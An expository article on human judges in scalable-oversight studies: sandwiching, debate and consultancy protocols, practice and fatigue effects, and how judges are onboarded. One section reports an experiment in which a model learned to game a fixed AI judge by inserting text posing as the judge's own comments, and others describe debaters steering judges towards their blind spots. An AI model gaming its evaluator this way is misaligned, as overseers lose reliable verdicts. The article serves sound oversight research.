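# Training, practice and learning effects among human judges in AI oversight studies

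## What human judges do in oversight studies, and what they can learn

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. This matters in practice because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments. People score or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. When people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training rewards answers that merely sound true.

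Many proposed methods for overseeing AI rely on a person to read what an AI system has produced and decide whether to believe it. Oversight studies test that step. A judge, the person who decides which answer is right, faces an expert who knows more, and the researchers count how often the judge is correct. The judge represents an overseer, someone who supervises an AI system in actual use. Judges pick up skills and shortcuts from one case to the next, and they get tired, so their score depends partly on when the researchers measure it.

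### Sandwiching

Researchers can't mark a judge's answers unless someone can check them. They usually solve this problem with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues first tried out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then work with the model to get reliable answers, and they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only mark the results at the end.

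Cotra uses medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also a good deal of outdated research and uninformed posts. Cotra asks whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors could then check whether the group had succeeded. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone will be in once AI systems outdo the best experts, except that doctors can still catch the mistakes.

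In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so that they could check answers against a key instead of relying on experts. On a set of specialised exam questions, unaided people got 57% right and the model alone got 66% at best. People who could chat with the model got 75%, against an estimated 90% for experts. The trial was small, with four people per task after the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well alone. According to their notes, participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, though much of what they learned was about that one model.

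### Debate, consultancy and the hidden passage

Those participants could question the model however they liked. Most later studies use a protocol, a set procedure for how the judge gets help and reaches a verdict. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts (human or AI) argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest side the advantage. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the researchers assign the expert the correct answer half the time.

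*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where one person faces one expert who may be lying. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) fairly objects that comparisons with consultancy can make it look weaker than it is when the consultant must defend an answer it would never have endorsed.

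The experts also need to know something that the judge does not. Most of the human studies create this gap with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers take questions about old science-fiction stories and keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The experts read the story, while the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments, and short quotations that software checks against the text. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helps the judge. In 91% of the cases that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

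Hiding the passage from judges seems to matter a great deal. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, let judges consult the story for up to five minutes, and found that arguments and counter-arguments did not make them more accurate. Perhaps those judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. When the passage is hidden, judges have to rely on the experts. But the experts' only advantage is then information, whereas a future AI system might also reason or persuade better than its overseer.

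### The two main human studies

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, who took turns as judges and experts. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn, could question the experts, and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, too close to tell apart. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one.

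Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as the experts in every debate and consultancy. Their main model, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted each argument sixteen times, and a second program kept the draft it rated most persuasive. The researchers hired 30 judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and collected 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Verdicts were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

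Both studies found a gap of about ten points, although they used different judges, experts and feedback rules. The first study showed judges the correct answer after every case, while the second did so only during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the wider set of experiments, that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

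These results come from studies that used GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which are far behind the models of 2026, and it is hard to say whether judges would do better or worse with newer models. In two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. A better model would make that mistake less often, but it would presumably also lie more convincingly.

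*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest human study, and used Claude Opus 4.5 and 507 participants across five conditions. The questions concerned little-known science and technology, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy produced no gain. These results point in the same direction as the earlier work, but the accuracy levels are not comparable because these judges often began with a wrong opinion and no passage was hidden from them.

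### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If a judge is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts, nine should be right. If only seven are, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Two judges can have the same accuracy and very different calibration. Say that each gets eight cases out of ten right. One always reports 80% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, while the other always reports 95%. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by a rule that exposes the difference:

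score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Ignoring rounds, the first judge averages −0.72 and the second −0.92, because each confident mistake loses more than four points. A judge who says 50% every time scores −1. This judge is perfectly calibrated when half the correct answers are A and half are B, but gives no information about which answer is correct, so calibration alone is not enough.

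Researchers summarise calibration in one number by sorting verdicts into bands of similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. For example, if judges get seven of ten verdicts right at 90% confidence (a gap of 20 points) and six of ten right at 60% (no gap), the error is 0.10. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the error was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy, and judges in every setting were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure. Khan and colleagues found that judges in their debates were underconfident, being right more often than they expected. Those judges had practised on a calibration game beforehand, which may or may not explain their underconfidence.

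### From the first case to the fiftieth

Five things change in a judge during a study: familiarity with the interface, skill at the protocol, understanding of how the particular model argues, knowledge of the question set, and tiredness. They change at different rates and often in opposite directions. Suppose a hypothetical judge, Maya, works through fifty hidden-passage debates between two copies of one AI model and learns the correct answer after each verdict. Fifty is close to the load in the main test by Khan and colleagues.

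In her first case, Maya struggles mostly with the interface. She overlooks the colour that marks an unconfirmed quotation, and she enters her confidence against the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attributed 4% of wrong debate verdicts to this second kind of mistake. Most of these problems disappear after a handful of cases, so her score rises even though she is no better at weighing arguments. Familiarity also has a small drawback, because once she no longer needs to study the screen, she can click through it without paying attention.

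Skill at the protocol comes more slowly. At first Maya ends the debate as soon as she feels convinced. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. After getting a few cases wrong this way, Maya waits for the reply, which should also help her with other questions and other models. She may also settle on a worse rule, such as assuming that any unanswered claim must be true. That is reasonable with two excellent debaters, but in 46% of those same wrong verdicts the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well, and in such a debate the rule would lead her to side with the dishonest one.

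By about the twentieth case, Maya has learned how the model tends to behave. The judges at New York University traded tips about this. An AI expert that offered few quotations, or quotations unrelated to its claims, was probably defending the wrong answer, and asking it to summarise the whole story sometimes made it reveal the correct one. Such tips raise a judge's score as long as the model behaves the same way. If the researchers bring in a new model at case thirty, Maya may keep relying on signs that no longer indicate honesty, and do worse than a newcomer would.

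A judge also learns the question set. After thirty magazine stories, she has some idea of how such stories tend to end and how the question writers make up tempting wrong answers. This knowledge was useful in the study by Michael and colleagues, because the instructions told judges to pick whichever answer the question writer had marked as correct, but an overseer outside such a study has no question writer to second-guess. Judges also pick up some false patterns. Several of those who worked for Parrish and colleagues reported choosing the more detailed answer, which could easily mislead them. Both main studies limited each judge to one question per story. That keeps knowledge of the plot from carrying over, but judges can still learn the genre and the question writers' habits.

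Tiredness builds up within a sitting and mostly lifts after a night's sleep, while the other four changes tend to stay. Late in a long afternoon, Maya misses an argument that would have settled the case. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the wrong verdicts on human debates at New York University, though that figure does not separate misses caused by tiredness from those caused by carelessness. Tiredness can also improve a score. The rule above deducts 0.05 for each extra round, so a tired judge who stops early and happens to be right scores slightly higher than a careful one who takes more rounds.

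Maya might get seven of her first ten cases right and seven of her last ten, and still have learned something. Bowman and colleagues compared the first and second halves of their participants' work with the model and found an average improvement of 0.7%. A change that small is consistent with no learning, and about equally consistent with learning that was offset by tiredness. Maya's calibration could also have changed. If she was 90% sure of each of her first ten verdicts and 70% sure of each of her last ten, she began overconfident and ended with her confidence matching her accuracy.

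### When experience looks like an effect of the protocol

The changes in Maya matter most when researchers compare protocols. Suppose that debate and consultancy are equally good, and that judges get 70% of their first 25 cases right and 80% of their next 25. If a study uses consultancy for the first 25 cases and debate for the next 25, judges will score 70% with consultancy and 80% with debate. This ten-point advantage for debate is as large as the gap in either main study, but it comes entirely from practice. If the order were reversed, consultancy would have the ten-point advantage. A reader who sees only the two averages cannot detect this, so it is important that researchers report how experienced their judges were under each protocol.

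A similar effect could have biased the 2023 result, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through, when their judges already had plenty of practice at debate. The direction of the bias depends on what the judges had learned. If they had mostly learned general skills, such as using the screen and reading quotations critically, that experience improved the consultancy results, and the true gap is wider than ten points. If they had mostly learned skills specific to debate, their inexperience with consultancy worsened its results, and the true gap is narrower. The difference remained statistically significant, though barely (p = 0.049), when the researchers allowed for some judges being better than others. But that analysis treats each judge's skill as fixed, so it cannot detect whether judges improved as they judged more cases.

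Practice is unlikely to explain all of the difference between protocols, since Khan and colleagues mixed the protocols for each judge and still found a ten-point gap. Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects more simply by giving each participant a single case, which also meant that all their judges were beginners.

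## Deciding whether judges should be practised or new to the task

Whether beginners are suitable judges for a study depends on which overseers they represent, because overseers' jobs differ. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgment to curate training data, learn people's preferences, audit a system and supervise it in use. Someone who audits an AI agent's code for a living will do it hundreds of times, whereas someone who compares two chatbot answers for a few minutes may never do it again.

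Safety institutes and laboratories have said more about what judges should know than about how much practice they should have. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes human raters who know less about the task than the model does and who may get help from other AI systems that also know less. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a team that includes a UK AISI researcher, recruited 416 people from a pool that the recruitment platform Prolific keeps for AI tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model as the judge, and they suggest that each generation of models might judge the next. None of this settles whether human judges should be practised or new to the task, so researchers have to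 decide that themselves, preferably before they recruit anyone.

### The case for practised judges

The simplest argument for using practised judges is that employers train their staff. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes this as a difference between engineering and science. Most social scientists want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so they try not to change the people they study. AI developers want the best possible judgments, so they can train their judges and drop the ones who do badly. A study of untrained people picked at random may therefore measure a kind of oversight that nobody would choose to rely on.

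Irving and Askell want experiments to find out how well people judge by default, whether researchers can pick out the good judges, whether skill carries over between subjects, and what kind of training works. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did with forecasters. In that project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. These results are encouraging, but unlike forecasters, people who judge a system that knows more than anyone may never learn whether they were right.

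Training could determine whether debate works at all. Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses, helping a strong judge follow good arguments they could never have come up with, but giving a judge who likes having their prejudices confirmed increasingly clever reasons to keep them. If so, debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and researchers who test a protocol on beginners could reject it even though it would work well with trained staff. Irving and Askell call this an intuition, and warn that the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short.

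Michael and colleagues had a different reason for wanting experienced judges. They revealed the correct answer after every case to get as close as they could to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, judges might start out trusting whichever debater quotes more. Dishonest debaters would respond by padding their speeches with quotations. Judges would then learn to check whether the quotations support the claims, and the debaters would have to choose them more carefully. Once neither side can gain from another change, accuracy should settle. That long-run accuracy matters more than accuracy in the first week for a system that will run for years.

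Nineteen people probably did not get very close to this state in 413 sessions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never discovered. They also say that judges may not be told the correct answers once a debate system is in use. That is a serious problem for the argument, because judges learn from those answers, while debaters can learn from the verdict in every debate. Without an answer key, the debaters can keep adapting after the judges have mostly stopped, and the system may settle into a worse state than the study did.

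They still plan to give judges continuous feedback in future work. They propose to recruit skilled judges who are not experts in the subject and train them in calibration. The judges' verdicts would train an AI judge, which would then train AI debaters, and people would keep supplying new verdicts as the debaters improved. These human judges would be experienced, but they would regularly face debaters better than the ones they had practised on.

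Training many judges would also be expensive. Irving and Askell think that aligning an advanced system might take tens of thousands of people, and nobody could coach them all as closely as a panel of 19. Selecting good judges is cheaper than training them, but researchers first need a way to identify them. Khan and colleagues did not want to select on correct answers, so they kept the judges who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. This is a sensible workaround, but it can also select judges who agree because they were all misled in the same way.

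### The case for new judges

Future overseers will face models and questions that nobody has practised on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research will probably make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Training the agents also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the ones they tend to miss. If this is right, judges who practise on today's mistakes are preparing for mistakes that later models will no longer make. UK AISI similarly expects that people who audit AI agents' work will often not know the code they are reviewing.

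Practice also teaches judges how often to expect a lie. Judges who practise on standard consultancy, where the consultant lies in half the cases, learn to be suspicious and might reject many sound answers from a model that is right 19 times out of 20. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, instead told their participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, which is closer to real working conditions. They suspect that even highly trained judges may trust a model too much, assuming it is competent because somebody is paying them to evaluate it.

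Using new judges also avoids the risk that a long study will turn its judges into experts. Michael and colleagues note that judges become more familiar with a topic as they work. Using a new story for each case limits this problem, but judges in a study about tax law might eventually learn enough to catch errors without the debaters' help. The study would then no longer be about people supervising something that knows more than they do.

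But new judges are unfamiliar with more than a real overseer would be. A future overseer will be new to the model, and perhaps to the subject, but should know how to use the interface and when to wait for a rebuttal. Beginners often know neither, and no sensible organisation would put them in charge of a powerful system before they had learned both. A study of beginners therefore partly measures a problem that a short training session could fix.

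### When the model learns and the judges do not

Kenton and colleagues show that a model can learn to exploit a judge that doesn't adapt. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge, which stayed the same throughout training, accepted its answer. Before long, the judge was accepting more answers, but fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. By 30% of the way through training, the model was adding comments written as if by the judge or a critic to about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it even faster.

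The protocol made a large difference even though the judge couldn't learn. When a copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Letting the solver reply to the critic also helped when the judge was weakened. But the researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms, because critics without a limit won almost every time by writing more. Khan and colleagues also found that the protocol mattered with AI judges. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate.

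It is unclear how far this applies to people. Kenton and colleagues caution that their judge and their solver had similar designs and training, and that the gap between humans and a superhuman system could lead to different kinds of failure. A person would probably notice a solution written as if by the judge. But people also have blind spots, which a model trained on their verdicts can find.

A steady supply of new judges resembles the unchanging judge in this experiment, because each newcomer arrives with roughly the same weaknesses and no memory of the tricks that fooled earlier judges. A panel that keeps getting feedback is harder to exploit because it can adapt. A panel that trained a year ago and has had no feedback since is as fixed as the newcomers, and may be more predictable if everyone on it learned the same rules. Whether judges are still learning therefore matters, as well as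 how much practice they have had.

### Do new judges give a lower bound?

A common defence of using beginners as judges is that their results give a lower bound on how well a protocol will work. If practice can only help, a protocol that works for beginners will work at least as well for trained staff. This is reasonable when the model and the questions stay the same and practice doesn't teach judges bad habits. In real oversight, the model will often change because developers will keep training it.

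Irving's *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains how the questions can change as well. People may get only a small fraction of questions wrong, but that fraction depends on the mix of questions, and trained debaters may steer the argument towards a very different mix from the one people normally meet. Accuracy measured on ordinary questions is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy in debates. For example, suppose beginners are right on 98% of ordinary questions and always wrong on the other 2%. If debaters learn to steer the argument so that 30% of debates turn on questions from that 2%, the beginners' accuracy drops to 70%.

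Researchers can at least observe which questions trained debaters steer towards, and test judges on those. The harder problem is that these questions may have no known answers. A partial solution, from the discussion below Irving's post, is to give some of them to larger and more expert teams with more time.

Beginners can also do well for reasons that won't last. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the trial by Bowman and colleagues and found that the participants probably owed part of their success to knowledge the model lacked. Someone who answers the questions they know and trusts the model on the rest can outscore the model without weighing any arguments. As models gain more of the knowledge people have, this advantage shrinks, and later beginners may score below the supposed minimum.

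Even a true lower bound on accuracy may not be a lower bound on useful oversight, because average accuracy can stay about the same while judges do worse on the questions where oversight is most needed. Shi and colleagues tested help from a model that offered up to three possible answers with reasons. The overall accuracy of three-person committees barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions the model got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

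Practice could have the same effect. If a model is right 90% of the time, a new judge who accepts 80% of its correct answers and catches half of its errors will be right in 77% of cases. With practice, the judge may notice that the model is usually right and start accepting everything. Accuracy would then rise to 90%, but the judge would no longer catch any errors.

The lower-bound argument is weakest when researchers want to compare protocols. Suppose beginners score 75% with debate and 65% with consultancy, while practised judges score 85% and 83%. Practice helps with both protocols, so the beginners' scores are lower bounds, but debate's advantage falls from ten points to two. Irving and Askell hope that comparisons between protocols will carry over to future systems better than absolute scores do. They may be right, but only if practice helps by a similar amount with each protocol.

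### Four kinds of judge

Much of this disagreement comes from treating practice as a single thing. A judge can be practised at the protocol without knowing the model or the subject, or the reverse.

| | Familiar with the model and subject | Unfamiliar with the model and subject |
|---|---|---|
| Practised at the protocol | A long-running panel, such as the judges of Michael and colleagues late in their study | A future overseer, trained in the protocol but facing a new model and new questions |
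| New to the protocol | A regular user of the model who judges a debate for the first time, in their own field | A crowdworker study, or any study that gives each newcomer one case, as Carro and colleagues did |

A future overseer will know the oversight protocol but be unfamiliar with the material, and each of the two usual kinds of study matches only one of these conditions. Crowdworkers are new to both the material and the protocol, while a long-running panel has become used to both. An overseer's familiarity will also change over time, because people get to know a model as they work with it, and then a new model replaces it.

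The judges at New York University also moved between cells. When consultancy began in June 2023, they knew the stories and the experts but not the protocol. By the time GPT-4 joined in July, they knew how to judge a debate but had not yet judged GPT-4. In those early AI debates, the judges were in a position fairly close to that of a future overseer, although the stories were still of the same kind. They were less accurate with GPT-4 than with human debaters, but unfamiliarity may not be the reason, because GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story and so gave them less evidence.

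Researchers could study how well overseers handle a new model by training judges with one model and subject and testing them with another. Suppose a trained panel scores 84% with the model and subject it knows and 72% with new ones, while newcomers score 65% on the same new cases. Practice is still worth seven points after the change, and the other twelve points came from familiarity with the original model and subject. If the researchers published only the 84%, readers would expect too much of overseers who have just received a new model.

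### Choosing the judges

As a rule, researchers should give judges the practice that the eventual overseers will have had, then test them on whatever will be new to those overseers. If the study is about trained staff who will supervise future systems, judges should practise the protocol until they are comfortable with it and then be tested on a model and a subject they haven't seen. If it is about members of the public who rate a few answers, it is better to use newcomers who each judge one or two cases. A long-running panel with regular feedback is best for measuring how well a protocol works once both sides have adapted, but its score applies only to the model and subject it has practised on.

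If the model will keep training on human verdicts, testing any of these groups once isn't enough. The researchers should test their judges again on the newly trained model and include the kinds of questions it has learned to steer towards.

Using both practised and new judges costs more, but it is worthwhile when researchers want to present the result as a lower bound or to rank protocols, or when nobody yet knows who the overseers will be. Researchers should choose at random who gets practice, because people who volunteer for months of judging probably differ from people who sign up for an hour. Both groups should then judge the same new cases, and researchers should report separately how each group did on the cases where the model was wrong.

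If the protocols rank in the same order with practised judges as with new ones, the choice of protocol doesn't depend much on practice; otherwise, any recommendation has to specify the judges' training too. Irving counts the training of judges as part of a debate's design, so debate with trained judges and debate with beginners are in effect two different protocols. When there is only enough money for one group and the question is about future overseers, practised judges with unfamiliar material are usually the best choice, because a few hours of practice is much easier to arrange than access to a future model.

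## Preparing judges: instructions, tutorials and comprehension checks

Onboarding teaches new judges the interface and the rules before their results count. Researchers usually explain the task, go through a worked case, check that the judge has understood, watch the judge handle a first case, and decide whether the judge is ready. Any of these steps can reveal something about the answers or the result the researchers hope for.

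The time researchers spend preparing judges varies widely. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants got a guided tour of the screen and two training images, then had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with advice from an AI. Khan and colleagues spent a week on training and another on selection. A quick tour is probably enough for labelling pictures, but judges in a debate need to know more because the experts are trying to persuade them.

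### Explaining the task

Judges need to know what counts as a correct answer, what the experts can see, and how the software marks quotations. When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, the judges given the early instructions believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They began to discount unverified quotations only after the researchers explained the marking system more explicitly. People may make the same mistake if they see a colour code with no explanation.

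Judges should also know what the experts are trying to achieve. This matters more in consultancy than in debate, where judges can already see that the two sides disagree. Nothing in a consultancy shows the judge that the consultant may be defending a wrong answer. A judge who thinks the consultant is a neutral adviser knows less than a real overseer, who would presumably know how developers had trained the system.

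It is harder to decide what to tell judges about how often the experts are wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe two relevant earlier studies. Cai and colleagues worked with 21 pathologists to find out what clinicians want to know about an AI before they use it. Yin and colleagues found that telling people a model's accuracy affects how much they trust it, but that the effect fades quickly once they see the model at work. If the same is true of judges, a stated error rate matters most for newcomers who judge only one or two cases.

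Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, give people a card with basic facts about the model, an idea partly inspired by the work with pathologists. The card lists the model's inputs, outputs, training data and training objective, the average accuracy of the model and of people, and the model's accuracy by type of case. For a model that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, the card listed an average accuracy of 78%, but 62% for images with one to four traffic lights.

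This breakdown is important because an average can mislead. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of sentences. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3%. If researchers give judges only the difficult sentences but tell them that the AI is right 88% of the time, the judges will trust it too much. Researchers should state the accuracy for the kind of case the judges will see, or leave the figure out.

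In consultancy, even accurately telling judges how many consultants will defend the wrong answer can help them guess the answers. If a judge knows that the number is exactly five out of ten, and five of the first six consultants turn out to be honest, the last four must all be defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing each consultant's side at random, without balancing the numbers for each judge. Researchers who do the same can tell judges that every consultant is equally likely to be defending either answer, whatever happened in earlier cases.

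### Worked cases and tutorials

Worked examples show judges what the rules mean in practice, but people often learn the wrong thing from examples. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested several tutorials on people spotting fake hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from a travel site, and crowdworkers wrote the fake ones about imagined stays.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 480 people to one of five tutorials or to no tutorial, then asked them to judge, unaided, whether each of 20 reviews was fake. One tutorial was a list of rules from the research literature, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Three others each had ten examples, and the fifth combined the rules with examples. Participants guessed whether each example was fake, then saw the correct answer, a model's prediction, and the words that most influenced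 that prediction.

People who had a tutorial got about 60% of the reviews right, while the model got 86%. Every tutorial group did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the list of rules and for ten random examples. Carefully selected examples did not beat random ones, although the researchers had predicted they would. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well the tutorials worked. About 90% of those who had both rules and examples called the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but no tutorial was significantly better than another.

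Help during the task had a larger effect. In a second experiment, also with 480 people, everyone had the combined tutorial, and highlighting the telling words in each review raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. A third experiment of the same size found that training still helped when people could see highlights. Researchers can't highlight the telling words in a debate without doing part of the judge's job, but they can keep a short summary of the rules on the screen. Participants in a smaller preliminary study wanted such a summary because they could not remember all the rules.

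That smaller study, with 16 engineering students who thought aloud as they worked, also shows how examples can mislead students. Of the 12 who had studied examples, seven relied on words they had memorised. One decided that "Chicago" and "my husband" were signs of a fake. All 12 were confused about why the highlighted words mattered, so they made up their own reasons. The researchers concluded that tutorials should explain why a feature is informative as well as point it out.

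Another problem with the examples was that the model happened to classify all ten correctly. A judge who sees this will expect the model to keep succeeding. A debate study would have a similar problem if its only worked case were an easy win for the honest debater.

Two worked cases are better than one, provided that no superficial feature identifies the honest debater in both. If the honest debater quotes more in the first case, the dishonest debater should quote more in the second. The explanation should show exactly where the losing argument fails, for instance that a quotation is real but describes a different character. The cases should also come from outside the test material. Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions about magazine articles and tested them on hard questions about science fiction.

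### Checking that judges have understood

Some of the students Lai and colleagues interviewed thought an AI had written the fake reviews. The instructions said otherwise, but these students had not read them. For the large experiments, the researchers added three comprehension questions about what "deceptive" meant in the study, which colour marked a word, and what the training would involve. They excluded anyone who failed these checks.

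Checks like these take little time, and they catch misunderstandings that would otherwise look like poor judgment. But judges may also learn from the questions what to pay attention to. Someone who has just answered a question about invented quotations will look for them, perhaps more carefully than an overseer would. Questions should therefore cover rules that every judge has to know anyway, and leave out the effects the study is meant to measure.

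In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants read a debate about who was the culprit in a story. They answered questions about the task before a practice round, and questions about the story after their verdict. Questions about bias also came after the verdict, so that participants would not look for bias while they read.

The same researchers dropped 31 of 400 people for failing the story check or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Excluding people who did not read the debate makes sense, but exclusions made after the verdict can distort a comparison between protocols. If one protocol's transcripts are more confusing, more of its judges will fail the check, and removing them will make that protocol look clearer than it is. Researchers should report how many people failed under each protocol and give the results with and without them.

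A good comprehension question has a wrong answer that a careless reader would choose. "Are the debaters trying to persuade you?" is too easy. "Can a verified quotation support a wrong answer?" is better, because many people will assume that verified means trustworthy. Judges who get it wrong should reread the rule and then answer a differently worded question, since otherwise they can pass just by switching their answer.

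### The first supervised case

A judge can pass a quiz and still misuse the interface, so someone should check how they handle a real case. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 professional annotators who compared pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators joined a live video call or watched a recording, depending on when they started, and then completed ten tutorial items. The team reviewed the completed items to make sure the annotators understood the procedure before they began their 100 judgments, in batches of ten.

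The annotators were not randomly assigned to the live or recorded version, so we can't tell from this study which works better. A live host can answer questions but may explain things differently to each group or show surprise at a verdict. With a recording, everyone gets the same explanation, but no one can clear up a misunderstanding. A reasonable compromise is to record the explanation and have someone available to answer questions in writing, where every later judge can see the answers.

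The supervisor needs to know why the judge made each choice, but asking during the case could change how the judge thinks. He et al. had their annotators explain each choice afterwards, while watching a replay of their screen activity. The annotators took just under a minute to make each choice and about five minutes to explain it. That is too slow for a whole study but practical for a first case.

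The supervisor should correct judges' mistakes about the rules and the interface but not comment on the merits of the arguments. Otherwise judges will learn the supervisor's way of weighing evidence, and a study with one supervisor will partly measure that person's opinions. Whether the supervisor should also reveal the correct answer depends mostly on what future overseers will be able to find out.

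### Deciding who moves on

Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications from freelancers to be judges and rated 56 of the applicants highly on two short pieces of writing. From these, they picked the 32 with the most relevant experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot with all 32, they kept the 16 who were most accurate after seeing the story.

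The researchers also used the pilot to choose a time limit. Three quarters of the good judges' first verdicts took no more than 101 seconds, and three quarters of their verdicts with the story took no more than 195. These add up to almost five minutes, so the main study set a five-minute limit for each judgment. This is a sensible method, because a guessed limit could make the study measure reading speed instead of judgment.

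Judges had more trouble with the confidence instructions. They moved a slider towards one answer or left it in the middle to abstain, and the researchers set the bonuses so that abstaining paid best for anyone less than about 60% sure. Judges still claimed more confidence than the researchers expected. In a survey, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought the point of the task was to pick an answer.

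The researchers then changed the bonuses to raise the confidence threshold for answering to about 75%. For example, a judge who was 65% sure could at first expect about 19 cents for a moderately confident answer and 15 cents for abstaining. Under the new bonuses, the same judge could expect 20 cents for abstaining and at most 17 cents for answering. The researchers also told judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, and that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often.

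After the instructions changed, abstentions among judges who had read the first round of arguments rose from 7% to 26%, while wrong answers fell from 20% to 13% and correct answers from 73% to 61%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy did not change significantly, so the new instructions seem to have made judges more cautious without making them better at judging which side was right. It is unclear how much of the change came from the new wording, the new bonuses introduced with it, or the extra practice judges had had by then.

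Khan and colleagues scored their judges by a rule that rewards honest confidence, but many judges thought they could maximise the score by always being as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score, told judges in plain words to aim for good calibration, and had them play a calibration game for one or two hours. A scoring rule can encourage honest confidence only if judges understand it, and a comprehension question is an easy way to test whether they do.

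Most oversight studies should let judges move on once they understand the task, which they show by passing the check and completing a case without a procedural mistake, even if their verdict is wrong. If researchers select judges by accuracy, as Parrish and colleagues did, their results apply only to selected judges, some of whom will have been lucky in the pilot. Selecting by accuracy makes sense when an organisation would choose its overseers the same way and has cases with known answers to test them on.

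### Onboarding by example regions

The procedures so far teach the task. Onboarding by example regions also teaches people when to trust a particular model. A region is a group of similar cases in which people would do better if they relied on the model more, or less, than they normally do. The 2023 version by Mozannar and colleagues works as follows:

1. The researchers record how people perform alone and when they choose to use the model's answer. These records show where people trust it too much or too little.
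2. An algorithm represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together, and searches for clusters where a change of habit would prevent the most errors.
3. A language model describes each cluster in words. The algorithm then finds cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it. A description that begins as "highway at night" may become "uncongested highway at night".
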